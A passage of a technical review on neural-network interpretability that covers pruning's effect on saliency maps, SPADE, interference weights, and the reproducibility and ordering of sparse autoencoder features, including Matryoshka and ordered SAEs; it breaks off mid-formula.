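In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) tested how pruning affects saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights from a small network that sorts images into ten categories. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed close to the original 84% even with 70% of the weights removed.

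Light pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. The effect peaked at about 10% pruning for maps based on plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image. To test faithfulness, Suwal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how fast accuracy fell. By this test, plain gradients were most faithful at 20% pruning and integrated gradients at 50% to 70%.

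Heavy pruning nevertheless blurred the concepts that another method extracted from the network. For the "parachute" class, the original network's main concepts were coloured canopies against the sky. At 30% pruning and above, these became mixed with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. This evidence comes from visual inspection of one class.

Zhang's results suggest caution about the faithfulness scores. In Zhang's pruned models, removing the highest-ranked pixels also lowered confidence quickly, which would normally count in favour of the maps, but so did removing pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. A steeper fall in confidence after pruning may therefore come from a more fragile network, and Suwal and colleagues' test has no random-order comparison to rule this out.

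### Pruning for one image

The SPADE method avoids replacing the network that people use. Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, make a temporary pruned copy for each image they want to explain. They first create variations of the image by cropping it, changing its colours or hiding parts of it. For each layer, they then find a sparse weight matrix W̃ that minimises

‖W̃X − Y‖²

where X contains the layer's inputs for these variations and Y its original outputs. They apply an existing explanation method to the sparse copy and then discard the copy.

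Pruning a trained network for a particular input is meant to separate different uses of the same neuron. For example, a neuron may respond to both car parts and cat paws, but only some of the neuron's connections matter for a photograph of a cat. In a small demonstration, Moakhar and colleagues trained a network to recognise points inside either of two circles. The standard method for visualising the output neuron always found points in the larger circle. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the same method found that circle instead.

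"SPADE: Sparsity-Guided Debugging for Deep Neural Networks" tested saliency maps against a known answer by training a classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever an image contained a certain emoji. A good map should rank the emoji's pixels highest. SPADE raised the AUC for this ranking, averaged over ten types of map, from 91.0% to 96.6%. Wong and colleagues' sparse decision layer gave 91.5%.

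Ordinary images have no known answer to check against, so the test for them used a faster version of SPADE and added pixels to a blank image in the map's order. The average score for how quickly the original network's confidence recovered rose from 44.2% to 47.2%, but for LIME, a popular method, it fell from 73.2% to 65.4%.

SPADE was also tested with 24 volunteers, who used pictures of what activates a neuron to choose which of two image regions activated it. Their success rate rose from 56.7% without SPADE to 69.8% with it. The correct answers came from another saliency method applied to the original network, so the success rate measures agreement with that method.

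The full version of SPADE takes about 16 minutes per image, while the fastest takes about 3 seconds. The connections SPADE keeps are relevant to one image, so they can't be read as a list of what matters to the network in general. SPADE also doesn't rank these connections, and the saliency method applied afterward is what ranks the pixels.

### Interference weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team score the connections between features instead of a network's stored weights. They use a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They replace its feed-forward layer with 4,096 sparse features that approximate the layer's output, and keep a correction for the remaining error.

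Tokens and features in this model communicate through a shared list of 256 numbers. Each one writes to the list in some direction and reads from it in some direction. The direct connection from i to j, called a virtual weight, is

wᵢⱼ = Σₖ (write direction of i)ₖ × (read direction of j)ₖ

Thousands of directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 256 dimensions, so some connections exist only because two directions happen to overlap. Turner and colleagues call a connection "interference" if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harms it.

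Their example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measure each connection's effect in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the connection. For a connection to a possible next token j, it is

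½ × w² × average of s² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation at the connection's source and pⱼ is the predicted probability of the token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective because it favours a plausible token. The other measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed. It is negative if the connection does harm.

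Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, while "utions" is about three orders of magnitude less effective than "T". The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, so size is not always misleading. But across the model, helpful and harmful connections had weights of every size. In a sample of connections, the most effective were all helpful, while the moderately effective included both helpful and harmful ones.

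Size also misled Turner and colleagues about a feature that responds to line breaks. Its largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text, which suggested that position controlled the feature. But position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

Effectiveness scores do rank connections, so someone can choose how many to remove. Turner and colleagues removed connections starting with the least effective and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 for the original model. Removing 70% of the connections raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse. Each score describes the effect of removing one connection alone, so the ranking may not give the best set of connections to remove at every level.

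The model is far from readable even after this pruning. It has 331 million connections when every virtual weight is written out, so removing 85% leaves about 50 million. In a random sample, about 48% of connections had positive helpfulness, but only about 2.4% of all connections accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million connections, and finding them all would take a lot of computation because it requires measuring helpfulness throughout the model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would reduce the number much, and think the model needs a better set of features.

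## Sparse autoencoders and what they leave undetermined

The usual way to look for a better set of features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations. This relies on the superposition hypothesis introduced earlier, in which each concept is a direction in a layer's activations. There can be more concepts than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for many almost perpendicular directions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average overlap (absolute cosine) of about 0.035, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Such small overlaps do little harm while only a few concepts are present at a time. But under superposition a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts, so its activation alone is hard to interpret.

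### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list f, and its decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry fᵢ is the activation of one unit, and each unit has its own direction dᵢ, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction is therefore a constant plus the directions of the few active units, each multiplied by its fᵢ. In a typical setup, a layer has 512 activations per token and the SAE has 8,192 units, of which 64 are active.

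The older type of SAE uses ReLU for σ and adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ

Developers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at 1. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

As in the lasso, the L1 penalty shrinks the activations that it doesn't set to zero. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations, a rule that goes back at least to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao and colleagues' training method applies the same rule to weights. BatchTopK limits the average number of active units per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more active units than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each unit.

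### When the dictionary is unique

The directions form a dictionary D. Suppose, leaving out the constant, that every activation is exactly x = Dz, where the code z has at most m non-zero entries. Whether x determines z depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is above 2m, the code is unique. Two different codes z and z′ for the same x would give D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2m non-zero entries, some set of 2m or fewer directions would then be linearly dependent, which a spark above 2m rules out.

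Take three directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

Any two of these vectors are linearly independent, but the three together are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active unit are unique because the spark is more than twice the number of active units, but codes with two active units are not. For example, the point (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃. Both codes satisfy a TopK rule with k = 2, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

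Any n + 1 directions in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so m can be at most n/2. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible. A simpler sufficient condition is that every pair of directions overlaps by less than 1/(2m − 1), the same limit as for correlated features in the lasso. For m = 64 that is about 0.008, well below the average overlap of random directions in 512 dimensions. A dictionary that fails this check may still have a high enough spark, but that is hard to confirm.

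An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt an older theorem to this case. Suppose two dictionaries of K directions both satisfy the spark condition and reconstruct the data exactly with m active units. If the data contain enough different combinations of active units, the two dictionaries can differ only in the order and scaling of their directions.

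The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of m × C(K, m)² examples, where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the K units. That is 940,800 examples for 16 directions and 3 active units, and more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 directions and 64 active units. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a simulation of the smaller case with 50,000 examples, Song and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty.

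Fixing the length of the directions removes the ambiguity of scale but not of order. Swapping units 1 and 500, along with their encoder weights and directions, leaves every reconstruction, the L0 count and the L1 sum unchanged. A dictionary of 16 units has about 21 trillion equally good orderings. So even when the data determine every feature exactly, the objective does not determine their order. Learning an order during training requires a different objective, such as the one Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) propose in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*.

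The data must also be varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together, like "cat" and "whiskers" in the earlier example.

### Agreement between training runs

Real activations are not exact sums of a few directions, and SAEs reconstruct them with some error. Nobody knows the true features, so researchers can't compare the learned ones with them. They can, however, train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights and see whether the features agree. If the features differ between runs, the data and the training procedure have not determined what the features are, though agreement would not prove that they are right.

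*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two runs shared only 30% of their features. The SAE had about 131,000 units and read from a feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They match the units of two TopK SAEs one to one and report an average cosine of about 0.80 on language-model activations, which is still an angle of about 37 degrees.

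The most detailed study is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They count a feature as recurring in another run if that run has a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. A feature is stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They made the same comparison for other types of SAE:

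| SAE type | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more reproducible than TopK, so TopK's advantage in Song and colleagues' simulation does not hold for these models, possibly because the simulated data had an exact sparse solution for TopK to find and real activations may not have one.

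In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs for each setting on Pythia-70m. After a billion tokens, 64% of features recurred in both other runs with k = 64, and 56% did with k = 128. Only 3% recurred with k = 256, where most units had almost stopped firing.

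These percentages depend heavily on the training recipe. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied the same layer of Pythia-70m with a dictionary twice as large. Without their regularisation, fewer than 10% of features had a match above 0.7 in another run. Training length could account for some of the gap. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Lim and colleagues also fed every run the same data in the same order, which probably made features easier to match across runs.

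Good reconstruction does not show that two SAEs have learned the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that features from smaller and larger samples converge as both samples grow, but only if the objective has a single solution, ignoring the order of the features, and training finds it.

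A plausible description of an SAE feature is also not evidence that the model learned that feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few stable features remained, but a language model could still write descriptions that predicted well when many of the SAEs' features would activate.

### Same region, different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions of unstable features differed from run to run, but each run's unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space. These features are therefore not just noise, since each run's set describes much the same region using different axes.

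They reproduced the effect with artificial data. In a 32-dimensional space, they made 80 generic directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane, then added up 8 directions for each example. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions in nearly every run, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorem does not cover this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, and the theorem requires a spark above 16 for codes with 8 active units. The simulation shows that having many directions in one plane is enough to produce unstable features, although it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

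Lim and colleagues found that features recurred more often when their directions lay close to others in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, since a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate. Crowding predicted stability with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active. They also checked that crowded features were not matching nearby directions by accident. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

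Even a stable dictionary does not determine the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different units on some inputs. The point (2, 1) in the earlier example shows how. The paper also matches the dictionaries of two runs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and reports an average cosine of 0.813, but only 39.8% of the units active on a token in either run were active in both. With 40 active units in each run, about 23 are shared and about 17 in each run are not.

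### Splitting, absorption and composition

A reproducible feature can still be a distorted one, because the sparsity objective sometimes makes a misleading code cheaper than a natural one.

Suppose that the network represents "female name" with a direction g and whatever is specific to "Lily" with a perpendicular direction l. Its activation is g for "Mary" and g + l for "Lily". Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both names exactly:

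| | Separate units | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "female name" unit | g | g |
| Direction of the "Lily" unit | l | (g + l)/√2 |
| Active units on "Mary" | 1 | 1 |
| Active units on "Lily" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 sum on "Lily" | 2 | 1.41 |

Without absorption, the "Lily" and "female name" units both activate on "Lily". With absorption, the "Lily" unit represents the whole activation and the "female name" unit is inactive. One active unit incurs a smaller L0 or L1 penalty than two, so training with either penalty favours absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a slot that another feature can use to reduce the error. The "female name" unit then activates on female names except "Lily", but its description would not mention the exception.

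This is feature absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a pair of features like these, L1 and TopK both favour absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. The uniqueness theorem does not rule it out here, because the data are not varied enough. "Lily" never occurs without "female name", so the direction l never appears without g.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a real case close to this example, in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. With 300 units, one unit fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer fired on those two names, because each had its own unit. The study also measured absorption on a larger scale, using units that detect a word's first letter. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs with 40 active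 units per token had an absorption rate of 0.49 and needed three units on average to capture each letter.

Feature splitting removes the general unit altogether. A dictionary with separate units for commas, full stops and question marks needs only one active unit per punctuation mark, while a dictionary that also had a general "punctuation" unit would need two. Even if the network itself uses the general concept, the split dictionary has no unit for it.

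Feature composition merges independent concepts, like A and B in the earlier comparison of description lengths. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can represent a red square using two of six units, one for each colour and shape, or one of nine units, one for each combination. The sparser code needs the larger dictionary, so merging becomes more likely as the number of available units grows.

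Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE's directions are basic units by training a second SAE on them. Many turned out to be combinations of simpler directions, often with an interpretable meaning, so even a large SAE is not made of basic parts. Small SAEs are also incomplete, because larger ones contain some features that they lack entirely. By contrast, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features, as one would expect if basic features exist. These SAEs were trained on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

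These distortions also affect measurements of importance. Ablating the absorbed "female name" unit does not change predictions after "Lily", even if the network relies on the concept there. With separate units, the predictions would change. The network is the same in both cases, so the ablation partly measures the dictionary.

### Activation and effect on the output

The activations of SAE units look like a natural measure of importance, and Gerasimov and colleagues mention that reading when they define an SAE. But fᵢ only measures how much of a direction is present. Its effect depends on what later layers do with that direction. Suppose the rest of the network computes a score y = r · x, where r is a fixed list of weights. Then

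effect of unit i on y = fᵢ × (r · dᵢ)

Consider two units with perpendicular directions and an exact reconstruction:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 |
| r · dᵢ | 0.1 | 3 |
| Rise in reconstruction error if removed | 100 | 4 |
| Change in y if removed | 1 | 6 |

The first unit is five times as active and 25 times as important for reconstruction, but the second has six times the effect on the output. Training on reconstruction error therefore devotes units to whatever is large in the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

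Frequency doesn't measure effect either. A unit that fires on 1% of tokens and changes the loss by 1 each time matters as much, on average, as a unit that fires on every token and changes it by 0.01. Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment shows the difference between frequency and effect in GPT-2. Their unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and their stable ones on 0.44%, so they switched off four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Switching off the stable features still damaged the model's predictions much more. Stability therefore correlates with effect to some degree, but it separates features into broad groups and doesn't rank the thousands of stable ones.

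Jedryszek and Crook describe two ways to account for the effect on the output when training a dictionary. One is the end-to-end SAE, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its reconstruction is inserted into the network, and it is trained to preserve the network's output. Using a unit for a large direction that later layers ignore then does not help the SAE meet that objective. The units still have no order, since renumbering them leaves the output unchanged.

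The other approach, which Martin-Linares and Ling proposed in 2025, selects features by their effect over repeated rounds of training. After each round, it scores every feature by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the next-token loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were removed. It keeps the highest-scoring features for the next round, with their encoder directions frozen, and retrains the others. Of about 65,000 features, only 197 persisted through the rounds. The ranking comes from the gradient scores, not from the sparsity constraint. Like Wanda's scores for weights, these scores estimate the effect of each removal separately.

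### Penalties against overlapping features

Several new training methods are designed to reduce the distortions or make features more reproducible. None of them orders the features, because their penalties also stay the same when the units are renumbered.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise directions that are too similar. For each unit, they find the largest cosine between its direction and any other, square it, and average over all units:

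average over i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

To save time, the method looks for similar directions only within random groups of 8,192 units. In the "Lily" example, the absorbed direction has a cosine of 0.71 with g, which adds 0.5 to the penalty for each of the two units, while separate directions add nothing. On Gemma-2-2B with 70 active units per token, the method reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%, and found 9% more distinct features, but its reconstruction was slightly worse.

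A possible drawback of pushing directions apart is that some concepts may really have similar directions. Lim and colleagues' finding that the crowded features in ordinary TopK dictionaries are the ones that recur adds to this concern. A separate test is needed to determine whether an orthogonality penalty makes features more or less reproducible.

Jin and colleagues' C2R also looks at how pairs of units behave over a whole batch of text. For each unit i and the unit j with the most similar direction, it adds a penalty proportional to

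cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where Zᵢ lists the activations of unit i across the batch, and the penalty counts only positive cosines. Take a batch with "Mary", "Jane", "Sarah" and "Lily". With separate units, the "female name" unit has activations 1, 1, 1, 1 and the "Lily" unit 0, 0, 0, 1, so the lengths add up to 2 + 1 = 3. With absorption the activations are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1.41, and the lengths add up to 1.73 + 1.41, or about 3.15. The L1 sums are 5 and 4.41, so the usual penalty favours absorption and this one does not. The cosine factor widens the difference, because it is zero for the separate directions.

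The reversal depends on the general concept occurring often enough without the specific one. If the batch had one "Mary" and three copies of "Lily", the summed lengths would favour absorption again. Jin and colleagues' own condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. On Gemma-2-2B, C2R had less absorption and splitting than both ordinary BatchTopK and OrtSAE, without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, had even less of both, but reconstructed activations less accurately. The "consistency" in C2R's full name refers to how units behave across examples in a batch, not to whether two training runs learn the same features.

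### Attempts to make runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook try to make separate training runs learn the same features by adding an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. In practice, the penalty acts on the encoder because the decoder directions have a fixed length. Their test matches encoders and decoders separately, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two units with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This is stricter than a cosine threshold on directions alone. With the penalty, the share of features common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35% among units that remained in use.

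Much of that gain comes from a smaller dictionary. With 40 active units per token, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the 16,384 units, leaving 1,699. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

They also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model judged whether the text moved towards the concept in the feature's description. Among features with a valid description, the success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. All 300 sampled features had a valid description without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8.0%, and most of the improvement disappears.

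Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to bring SAEs closer to the conditions under which codes are unique. They first allowed negative activations, so that a concept and its opposite can share a direction. They then penalised overlap among directions that tend to be active together. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. The table gives the overlap in active units between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M. DINOv2 is an image model.

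| Version | Overlap, simulated data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

All three changes together almost solve the problem on simulated data with randomly drawn directions. On real activations from Pythia, the full version gives the best reconstruction, but its separate training runs agree with one another least. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training this version. Another possible explanation is that real activations have no single best sparse code of this kind.

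Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs to get one. The further training also made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that features that rarely recur can still be useful for reconstruction.

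## Training methods that put features in order

Renumbering a standard SAE's units does not change its loss, so training can produce an ordered dictionary only if the loss is changed to depend on the units' order. Most methods do this by sometimes making the network reconstruct its input from only the first few units. The units that contribute most to the reconstruction then tend to come first.

### Principal components

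Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For every K, reconstructing the data from the first K components gives the smallest squared error possible with K directions. Cutting the list at any length therefore leaves the best set of directions of that size, so the list is an importance hierarchy for reconstruction.

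A linear autoencoder also compresses data into K numbers and rebuilds the data from them, but it does not find this order. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) restates an older result that the K units together span the same space as the first K components, but each unit can be any mixture of those components. If a decoder Γ and a code x are optimal, then so are ΓT⁻¹ and Tx for any invertible matrix T.

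Suppose an autoencoder with two units is trained to reconstruct two independent quantities with mean 0 and variances 9 and 1. Any invertible encoder allows perfect reconstruction, because the decoder can undo it. Training therefore does not favor encoders that give the quantity with variance 9 its own unit or put that unit first.

### Nested dropout

Nested dropout creates that reason. At each training step it draws a random number b, sets every unit after the first b to zero, and reconstructs the data from the rest. The average loss is

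Σ_b p(b) × (error using only units 1 to b)

where p(b) is the probability of drawing b. Training always keeps the first unit, usually keeps the second, and keeps later ones less and less often, so information in an early unit reduces the error more often.

In the example, let unit 1 read the data along a direction at angle θ to the high-variance axis, and let unit 2 read the perpendicular direction. Unit 1 alone leaves an error of 1 + 8 sin²θ. If training keeps one unit or both with equal probability, the losses are:

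| Angle of unit 1 | Error with unit 1 only | Error with both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 45° | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90° | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The plain loss, shown in the "both" column, is zero at every angle. The nested dropout loss is lowest at 0°, where unit 1 carries the quantity with variance 9 and unit 2 carries the other.

Rippel and colleagues prove the general result for autoencoders with a linear decoder whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If every prefix length has some chance of being drawn, the only optimal solution is the list of principal components in decreasing order of variance, except that each component's sign is free and components with equal variance have no fixed order. PCA minimises the error for every prefix length at once, so any solution that minimises the average error must also minimise the error for every prefix length. This rules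 out mixing or swapping components with different variances.

In practice, the method rarely trains the late units. With the geometric distribution that Rippel and colleagues use, and a ratio of 0.9, about 0.5% of training steps keep more than 50 units, and about 0.003% reach the 100th. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each early unit once it has settled, so that training can focus on later ones. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes a 2002 method that adds up the errors of all the prefixes instead of drawing one at random, which takes more computation when there are many units. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, study a similar non-random version, along with a penalty on squared weights whose strength varies by unit. Both methods produce ordered components, but they converge slowly, and more slowly as the number of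 units grows.

Nested dropout also works in deep networks, although the theorem no longer applies. Rippel and colleagues used it to learn ordered codes of 2,048 bits for a search engine. The engine reads the query's code from the first bit and stops once few enough items match. With a million items, a search took about 200 microseconds, 15,000 times faster than comparing the query with every item.

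*Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (Bekasov and Murray, 2020) applies nested dropout to normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model the probability of data. On three-dimensional data with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the best version matched PCA, with a reconstruction error of 0.037 from one dimension and 0.003 from two. Without nested dropout, the same flow modelled the data equally well but had errors of 0.321 and 0.240. On small images of clothing, the ordering greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 of the 1,024 dimensions, but it made the log-likelihood about 4% worse. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026) applies nested dropout to image channels and finds that a moderate amount improves image generation without hurting reconstruction.

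A researcher can also set the order directly in the loss. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the error on input i is weighted by 0.9^i, and the network must compress 32 inputs into 8 dimensions. The network dropped the ten inputs with the lowest weights entirely and represented the other 22 well. With this method the researcher decides in advance what is important, whereas nested dropout derives an order from the data.

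### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, bring nested prefixes to sparse dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains a dictionary of 65,536 units on Gemma-2-2B with the loss

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m units, and m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 units contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one.

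The main purpose of the nested loss is to prevent absorption. In the earlier example, the network represents "Mary" as g and "Lily" as g + l. Suppose the smallest prefix contains the "female name" unit but not the "Lily" unit. With separate units, the prefix rebuilds "Lily" as g and misses l, so its squared error is 1. With absorption, the "female name" unit is inactive on "Lily", so the prefix misses both parts and the error is 2. The full dictionary rebuilds the name exactly in either case. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption, and this penalty can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

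With 40 active units per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed one unit per first letter where BatchTopK needed three. In the small model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had separate units for the names "Lily" and "Sue", and its unit for female words still fired on both. The method was also better at removing one concept from a classifier while leaving others intact. But it had no clear advantage on models that play chess and Othello, where the researchers knew what the features should be.

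The drawbacks are moderate. At the same sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. When more units were active, the language model predicted text about equally well with either reconstruction. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

The number and weighting of prefixes affect this balance. Three prefixes preserved the model's predictions better than five but allowed more absorption. Ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but clearly harmed predictions and made the units harder to describe automatically. Giving the larger prefixes more weight also improved predictions but increased absorption.

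The resulting order runs from general to specific, and early units tend to fire more often. This order holds only between the five groups of units. The order within each group is arbitrary, because swapping two of the first 2,048 units, or two of the last 34,816, leaves every term of the loss unchanged.

Small prefixes can also distort the general features they are meant to protect. Suppose a batch contains three names like "Mary" and one "Lily", and the first prefix has a single unit. If that unit points along g, the prefix's total squared error is 1. Tilting it about 17° towards l lowers the error to 0.70, because the unit then reconstructs some of the l in "Lily". The loss on the full reconstruction pulls the unit back towards g, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two losses. *Feature Hedging* (2025) starts a toy Matryoshka SAE from the correct features and tests how far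 different balances pull it away from them.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found another distortion using a simulated tree of 20 concepts. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parent concepts into their children. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate, but the directions it learned for children of the same parent pointed away from each other, unlike the true directions.

### An order for each input

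*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes a different kind of SAE, based on an algorithm called matching pursuit, which chooses units one at a time for each input. It starts with the whole activation as the residual r and repeats three steps:

1. Find the unit whose direction d has the largest product d · r.
2. Add that unit to the code with activation d · r.
3. Subtract (d · r)d from the residual.

Each step can only lower the error, so a user can stop after any number of units without retraining. On the simulated tree, this method recovered the separation between levels and the relations within them, as long as concepts at the same level did not overlap too much.

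This gives every input its own order, but the order is greedy and has the same weakness as forward stepwise regression. For example, the point (2, 1) has inner products of 2, 1 and about 2.12 with the earlier directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. Matching pursuit therefore picks d₃ first and then d₁, which leaves a squared error of 0.25, while d₁ and d₂ together would have left no error.

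### Ordered SAEs

The Ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues extend the Matryoshka idea by treating every unit as the end of its own prefix. For each input, the SAE selects the m most active units in the whole dictionary. The error is then measured using only the selected units among the first ℓ in the dictionary. The loss averages this error over all ℓ, usually with more weight on shorter prefixes. Swapping any two units now changes the loss, except in special cases.

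To measure order, Wang and colleagues match the units of two dictionaries by direction and compute the rank correlation of their positions,

1 − 6 Σⱼ (j − μ(j))² / (K(K² − 1))

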